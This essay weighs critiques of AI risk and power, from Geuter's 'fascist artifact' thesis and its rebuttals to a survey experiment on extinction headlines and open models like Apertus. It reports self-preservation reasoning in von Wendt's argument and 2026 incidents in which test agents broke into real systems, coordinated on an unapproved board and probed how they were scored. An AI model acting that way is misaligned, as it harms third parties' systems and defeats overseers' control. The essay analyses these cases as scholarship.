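Von Wendt's own case starts from principal-agent theory, the part of economics about getting someone else to do a job. When someone has a house built, for example, they can't say exactly what they want, the builder would like to do less work for the money, and the defects show up years later. Von Wendt expects these problems to be worse with AI, because people understand AI less well than they understand builders and can't take it to court.

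Von Wendt then considers an AI that pursues a goal and can plan using a model of the world that includes itself. He argues that it will try to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. For the same reason, it will try to gain influence and prevent anyone from changing the goal. He assumes that the machine is very good at planning and at manipulating people or technical systems. It doesn't have to be conscious or good at everything, and might be unable to fry an egg.

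Geuter's mockery of the magical machine therefore doesn't answer this argument. The argument is weakest when it moves from a perfect planner to a trained model. A perfect planner would have a reason to resist being switched off, but a trained model may not plan this way, or may fail if it does. Von Wendt said in 2024 that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents of this kind, because they didn't make and pursue long-term plans.

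Two years later, companies were testing AI agents on long cybersecurity tasks, and some broke into real systems outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four break-ins by its Claude models. Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment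 in these cases.

These incidents are hard to reconcile with Geuter's comparison of an LLM to a smartphone keyboard. Agents attacked other people's computers without permission while pursuing a task, which is a small-scale version of von Wendt's problem with the builder. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, because they don't show agents trying to gain lasting power, and a break-in at a software platform is far less serious than a threat to humanity's survival. Still, the incidents show that companies can lose control of a test, even with systems nobody would call superintelligent.

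Geuter could also fairly say that people caused part of the trouble. A misconfigured network is ordinary negligence, and a government can punish negligence without a theory of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a general form of this objection, that it is enough to guard against human recklessness and error. They answer that it may be necessary to study the extreme scenarios to learn which errors matter most.

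Academic writing on those scenarios has so far been a poor guide, which supports Geuter. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little to back them up. The papers defined AGI so vaguely that the reviewers suggest treating it as a mindset instead of a theory. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics on which any future AI would depend. Heil had interviewed von Wendt two years before the review.

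Bareis and colleagues collected the papers in September 2024, before the incidents, and excluded the books and blogs where much of this debate takes place. Their review therefore shows that the journal literature was thin. That is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of doom, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. They are also less careful about politics than about the papers. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, although they call him an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

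### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

In PROKLA, Geuter argues that the promise of AI diverts money and attention from known solutions. Other critics say that warnings of existential risk are also a diversion. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, for example, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. These critics' claim can be tested, at least as it applies to public opinion.

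Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have that effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 participants in the United States in February, 3,000 in May, half of them in the United Kingdom, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

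Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Those who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, these readers should also have given lower ratings to present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

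| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
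| Seriousness if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop in seriousness in the second experiment, just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Only this drop looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

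This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or jobs. Some safety-minded writers go further than this evidence, such as in the LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which treats the distraction claim as untrue. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Five headlines in a survey also differ from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

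The dispute is mostly about whether concern over extinction draws money and attention away from present harms, and the evidence is patchy. Müller and Spielkamp point to the 336 million dollars that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. This large sum would not necessarily have gone to victims of biased algorithms otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues offer examples from politics, including one from California. In 2024, the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. This shows that a government can attend to present harms during a loud debate about extinction, but it is only one state in one year, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs.

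### Long-term risks without a focus on AGI

Unlike Geuter, Müller and Spielkamp attack longtermism by name, but they are less dismissive of the dangers. They take long-term risks from AI seriously and accept that future people matter. They object to focusing only on AGI and to the calculations that make extinction outweigh everything else. Polls of AI experts about the arrival of human-level AI collect personal judgements about something that has never happened. Nobody can check these judgements against past cases, as one can with the odds of a coin flip, yet they are used in the calculations as if they were the same kind of number.

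Müller and Spielkamp's more original objection is that such calculations may give too much weight to dangers with a simple story. A misaligned superintelligence that kills everyone is easy to model. They think another route to collapse is comparably plausible, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then can't deal with an existential threat. They admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research. If they are right, someone who cares only about the far future should still spend a good deal on courts and elections.

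They are less convincing when they accuse the other side of believing that superintelligence is inevitable. That fits Altman, whom they quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. But they also name Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, and in the essay they cite, he demands that AI development be shut down, which would make no sense if he thought it couldn't be stopped. Von Wendt, who supports a moratorium, doesn't think superintelligence is inevitable either. He feared in 2024 that AI could become uncontrollable before the end of the decade, which would endanger people already alive.

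Müller and Spielkamp want companies to be accountable for the systems they are building now, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this needn't wait until the dispute over AGI is settled. If the law makes companies liable when their agents break into someone else's computers, the owners of those computers benefit at once, and the companies have a reason to improve containment before they test stronger systems.

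## Is AI political by its nature, as he argues?

Geuter worries more about what AI does when it works as its owners want than about the failures that a liability law deals with. In Bremen he explained this with the history of the Luddites.

As Geuter tells it in the Arbeitnehmerkammer slides, England had the world's largest textile industry in the 18th century. Rich men paid for the raw materials, but the workers decided how to make the cloth, because nobody else knew how. They could often arrange their own hours, and when they improved a tool, they kept much of the time it saved. The power loom threatened all this. Luddites smashed hundreds of machines in the name of General Ned Ludd, a leader they had invented so that nobody could catch him, and in 1812 the state made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites' opponents were the factory owners. Geuter quotes a 2021 book by Gavin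 Mueller, who thinks that saying the Luddites fought machines makes about as much sense as saying a boxer fights fists.

The history supports this reading even better than Geuter's version of it does. He speaks of power looms, but the title of the 1812 law names stocking frames, knitting machines that were by then more than two centuries old. Nottinghamshire knitters worked on such frames themselves and broke those of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods, so they can't have objected to the machine as such.

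### From workers to employers to suppliers

Geuter thinks AI shifts power in two steps. In the first, employers gain power by using AI to threaten their staff. His example is the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had to hire many people again after cutting jobs. He asks whether the new staff earn as much as the old ones and feel safe in their jobs, but gives no figures.

In the second step, the employers lose power to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. As software takes over parts of the work, staff lose the skill to do them, and the organisation gradually forgets how its processes work. It then can't easily leave its supplier, so the supplier can raise prices. Geuter says that anyone whose employer uses Microsoft 365 has seen this happen, because the product gets much more expensive every year without getting better.

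The second step is more convincing than the first, because it doesn't depend on whether AI does the work well. If anything, a better tool makes a company more dependent. But as the Microsoft example shows, companies were locked into office software long before chatbots. The risk of dependence is a good reason to be careful with suppliers, but it isn't yet an argument about AI in particular.

Geuter adopts Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI. *Defining AI as a political project* (2024) quotes at length from Alkhatib's *Defining AI*, which calls AI "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised structures of power. Geuter's German version adds organisations to those losing authority and autonomy, so it covers employers as well as employees. Alkhatib also calls AI a political artifact through and through, rejecting the usual idea that it is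 a technical object with political consequences.

The definition is practical because the people affected by a system can apply it without asking an expert. A benefits office might score claimants with a simple formula that no computer scientist would call intelligent. If neither the claimants nor the clerks can overrule the score, Alkhatib would count it as part of the project.

The drawback is that the main claim becomes true by definition. If AI means whatever centralises power, then a language model that a village library runs for its own readers isn't AI, and no example could count against the theory. Anyone who wants to find out whether language models centralise power has to identify them in some other way first. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) avoids this problem in *Artificial Intelligence* by listing seven ways the idea of AI operates in the world. Centralising power is only one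 of them, alongside naming a research field and hiding human labour.

### The bridge, the bomb and the fascist artifact

In mid-April 2026, Geuter was in Vienna for a panel on challenges to tech oligarchy, according to the programme of the American Austrian Foundation's *Ambassador Milton A. Wolf Seminar on Media and Diplomacy 2026* (2026). A week later, the forum user BlueMonday1984 (2026) shared his new essay, "AI as a Fascist Artifact". According to an anonymous outline, 1G-N15's Place's *AI as a Fascist Project Summary*, Geuter asks whether AI is connected to fascism or is merely something fascists use, and begins his answer with Alkhatib's definition.

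The technology news site OSnews approves of the essay and quotes a passage in which Geuter calls AI a machine for "epistemic injustice". Philosophers use this term for wronging people as knowers, for instance by refusing to take their word seriously. Geuter adds that AI replaces truth with whatever a tech elite wants it to be, and compares this to the way fascism replaces debate with belief in power and the leader.

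He relies on the political theorist Langdon Winner for the word "artifact". Winner distinguished two ways in which a technology can be political. First, someone may design it to settle a dispute in their own favour. Winner's example, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, is a group of about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He says Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s on, made them low on purpose. Buses couldn't pass under them, so poor people without cars couldn't get to the beach. A different planner could have built them higher. Second, a technology may require a particular political arrangement, whatever its designers choose. An atom bomb is so deadly that its owners need a strict chain of command, even in a democracy. Winner calls technologies of this second kind inherently political.

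Scholars dispute the bridge story. In *Do Politics have Artefacts*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges calls it a counterfactual parable, retold so often that hardly anyone dares to question it. Winner stood by the story in a later preface to his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (*A Baleia e o Reator* in Portuguese), citing a man named Koppelman, who recalled that the low bridges were meant to keep poor city residents away. Geuter's argument doesn't depend on the story, because he puts AI in the same category as the atomic bomb.

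He supports this with a maxim from the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer's point was that people should ignore mission statements and look at regular results. By this rule, if a complaints hotline never resolves a complaint, its purpose is to wear callers out. According to flyingpenguin, the results Geuter looks at include software that the data company Palantir markets for decisions about whom to kill, and image models that reproduce the racism in their training data. He also cites Marc Andreessen, who demands freedom from regulation for builders like himself but wants regulations that would silence their critics. By Beer's rule, AI's purpose is to produce such results. If AI is also like the bomb, a better owner wouldn't help, and Geuter calls for destroying it.

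The two ideas don't fit together as well as this suggests. Beer's maxim is about what a system does now, under its present owners. To put AI in the bomb's category, Geuter has to show that it would do the same under any owner, and he can't infer that from Palantir's behaviour. AI also translates web pages and helps doctors read scans, as Geuter wrote in PROKLA, and the maxim gives no reason to count the killing and leave out these uses.

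### Ottenheimer's rebuttal

Davi Ottenheimer, a security engineer who is president of flyingpenguin and writes its blog, gives the most detailed reply. He supports much of Geuter's politics and also calls Palantir fascist, but he thinks Geuter's argument is self-refuting and cites Beer's career as evidence.

In the early 1970s Beer built Project Cybersyn, a computer system for coordinating the nationalised economy of Chile under its socialist president, Salvador Allende. Geuter admires Beer, yet Cybersyn was a central system for steering an economy, similar in kind to the systems Geuter condemns. Ottenheimer argues that if Cybersyn was socialist because it served socialism, then a system's politics depend on who runs it and for what purpose. Geuter can't apply that rule to Cybersyn and also call AI fascist regardless of who runs it.

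Ottenheimer is right about the maxim but too hasty about Cybersyn. Beer's design gave a factory time to fix a problem before the system passed the alert up to the ministry. Some of the politics was therefore in the design, and an operator who wanted to command factories from the capital would have had to change the design. This helps Geuter a little, because it means the politics didn't depend only on who operated the system. It doesn't help his point about the bomb, because Beer could have designed the system differently.

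Ottenheimer also points to models built without a frontier lab. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, trained a language model called Apertus from scratch on data they had the rights to use. Pleias did the same with the Common Corpus, an open collection of texts. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, with no connection to a company. Ottenheimer compares this to the Amish, who, he says, refuse the public electricity grid because it would make them dependent, but don't mind a neighbour's windmill. In Bremen, Geuter had used the Amish on a slide to illustrate the popular misunderstanding that the Luddites rejected technology because they valued hard work. If Ottenheimer is right about the Amish, they are closer to the Luddites as Geuter understands them than the slide suggests.

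Readers of OSnews made a simpler objection, that AI is just a tool. This objection is weaker than Ottenheimer's, because a tool, such as a machine that only a large factory can afford, can suit some users much better than others. One reader added that a ban would leave AI to the people with the worst intentions. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to destroy AI, since a campaign is more likely to stop a university than an army. Nobody seems to have reported a public reply from Geuter to any of these critics.

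### Who can afford to train one?

Ottenheimer's comparison with nuclear weapons weakens his own argument. He mentions the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that the US Army introduced in 1961 and assigned to three-man crews. Its use was about as decentralised as a nuclear weapon's can be, but it still came out of Los Alamos and the state's weapons industry. He concludes that the bomb requires centralised production. By that standard, running Apertus on a laptop proves very little, because the Davy Crockett's crew didn't need to be near Los Alamos either. The test is whether anyone can produce a capable model without a great deal of concentrated capital.

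So far, nobody has produced a large model cheaply. The Swiss institutes released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on Alps, a national supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 graphics processors. The research programme behind it started with about 20 million francs and ten million hours of processor time, all publicly funded. A trade union or a hospital couldn't pay for that, but it could adapt the finished model for much less.

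Apertus doesn't match the strongest commercial models, and it was built with far less money. Geuter told his Bremen audience that the seven largest US technology companies had invested 102.5 billion dollars in a single quarter, nearly all of it from Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. The comparison is rough because these companies' data centres also store photographs and run other firms' websites. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted in Voices of VR (2026), says that deep learning, the method behind today's models, gives the greatest advantage to whoever has the most data.

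So training requires concentrated capital, but this is a weaker claim than Geuter's. A democratic state funded Apertus, and the institutes published the model with its code and a full account of its training data, whereas nuclear weapons programmes depend on secrecy. Railways and particle accelerators also take more money than any small group has, and democracies have built many of both.

Winner allowed for a middle position, which fits AI better than the comparison with the bomb does. A technology may be strongly compatible with a certain distribution of power without requiring it. Supporters of solar energy, for instance, have long argued that it suits small local producers, although a monopoly could run it too. Large language models suit big companies in the same way. Apertus shows that these models can exist outside such companies, but it hardly weakens the claim that the technology favours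 them. Governments that want a different result would have to keep paying for it as the models get bigger.

Alkhatib would not accept all of this. He writes that projects claiming to democratise AI usually just turn it into a commodity, and that open-source projects often help to create "little fiefdoms". Someone who downloads Apertus gets a free product but had no say in what its makers trained it to do. This complaint is fair for most open models, and a public institute could address it by giving users a vote on such decisions.

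None of this makes a model fascist. A few companies can dominate a market without a leader cult or the persecution of minorities, as has often happened in the oil industry. In *Technofascism*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) makes the more cautious claim that there are "striking resemblances" between historical fascism and some of the controls and ideas that come with digital technology. Such resemblances can be a useful warning, but they don't rule out AI without them.

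### Three related critics

The computer scientist Dan McQuillan comes closest to arguing that the method itself is political, because he starts from what the software computes rather than who owns it. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), he argues that machine learning draws boundaries between groups of people, and that under austerity officials use these boundaries to decide who deserves help. People can lose their rights by crossing a statistical threshold they have never heard of. One of his examples is NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It has counted painkillers for sick dogs against the owners, because the prescriptions were in their names, and doctors have then refused medication to people in severe pain.

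Apertus doesn't solve this problem, because an openly built model could score patients just as badly. But an income limit for housing benefit is also a boundary, and few people call it fascist. NarxCare is worse than an income limit for two reasons that legislators could change: patients can't see how it reaches the score, and many states force doctors to use the database under threat of professional sanctions.

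In *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*, Mühlhoff locates the danger in the tech industry's ties to the new right and asks how to identify the fascist tendencies that come from them. In his 2026 re:publica talk, he asked how democracies can limit the industry's power, which would be pointless if the technology allowed only one outcome. Engeler goes further and urges left-wing movements to do to AI, in both its physical and immaterial forms, what the Luddites did to the looms.

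Engeler opens with a line that Geuter also used on his last content slide in Bremen: "Some machines must be broken, so that they stop producing monsters." Below it, Geuter put another quotation, to the effect that bosses, not robots, are taking people's jobs. The two quotations point to different remedies. If the bosses are the problem, employees need a say over the machines, as the Luddites had before the factories. But a works council that negotiates good terms for using a machine only delays the damage if the machine itself is the problem. Most of the evidence in the talk is about bosses and suppliers, and supports giving employees a say.

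### Obedient machines

Geuter's theory matters for AI safety even in its weaker form. Much safety research aims at alignment, which often means getting a model to do what its developers intend. If the harm comes from who holds power, this kind of alignment doesn't remove it. A targeting system that follows every order is more dangerous to the people on its list than one that sometimes fails, and an employer who wants to monitor staff will prefer a reliable model. Some safety researchers share this concern and count a small group using obedient AI to seize power among the worst outcomes.

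Some rules apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Alkhatib also concludes that this threshold is arbitrary, because much smaller systems already do great harm. He is right about systems like NarxCare, but a threshold based on computing power picks out the companies that can afford the most of it. Someone who worries about concentrated power therefore has a reason to keep the threshold and add rules for small systems.

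The theory also has a limit that Geuter's Bremen talk doesn't address. If a cooperative owned its AI agents and every member had a vote on their use, the agents could still break into someone else's computers while pursuing a task, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026. The members would have gained power over tools that once belonged to their employer, but they would still need to know how to keep the agents under control.
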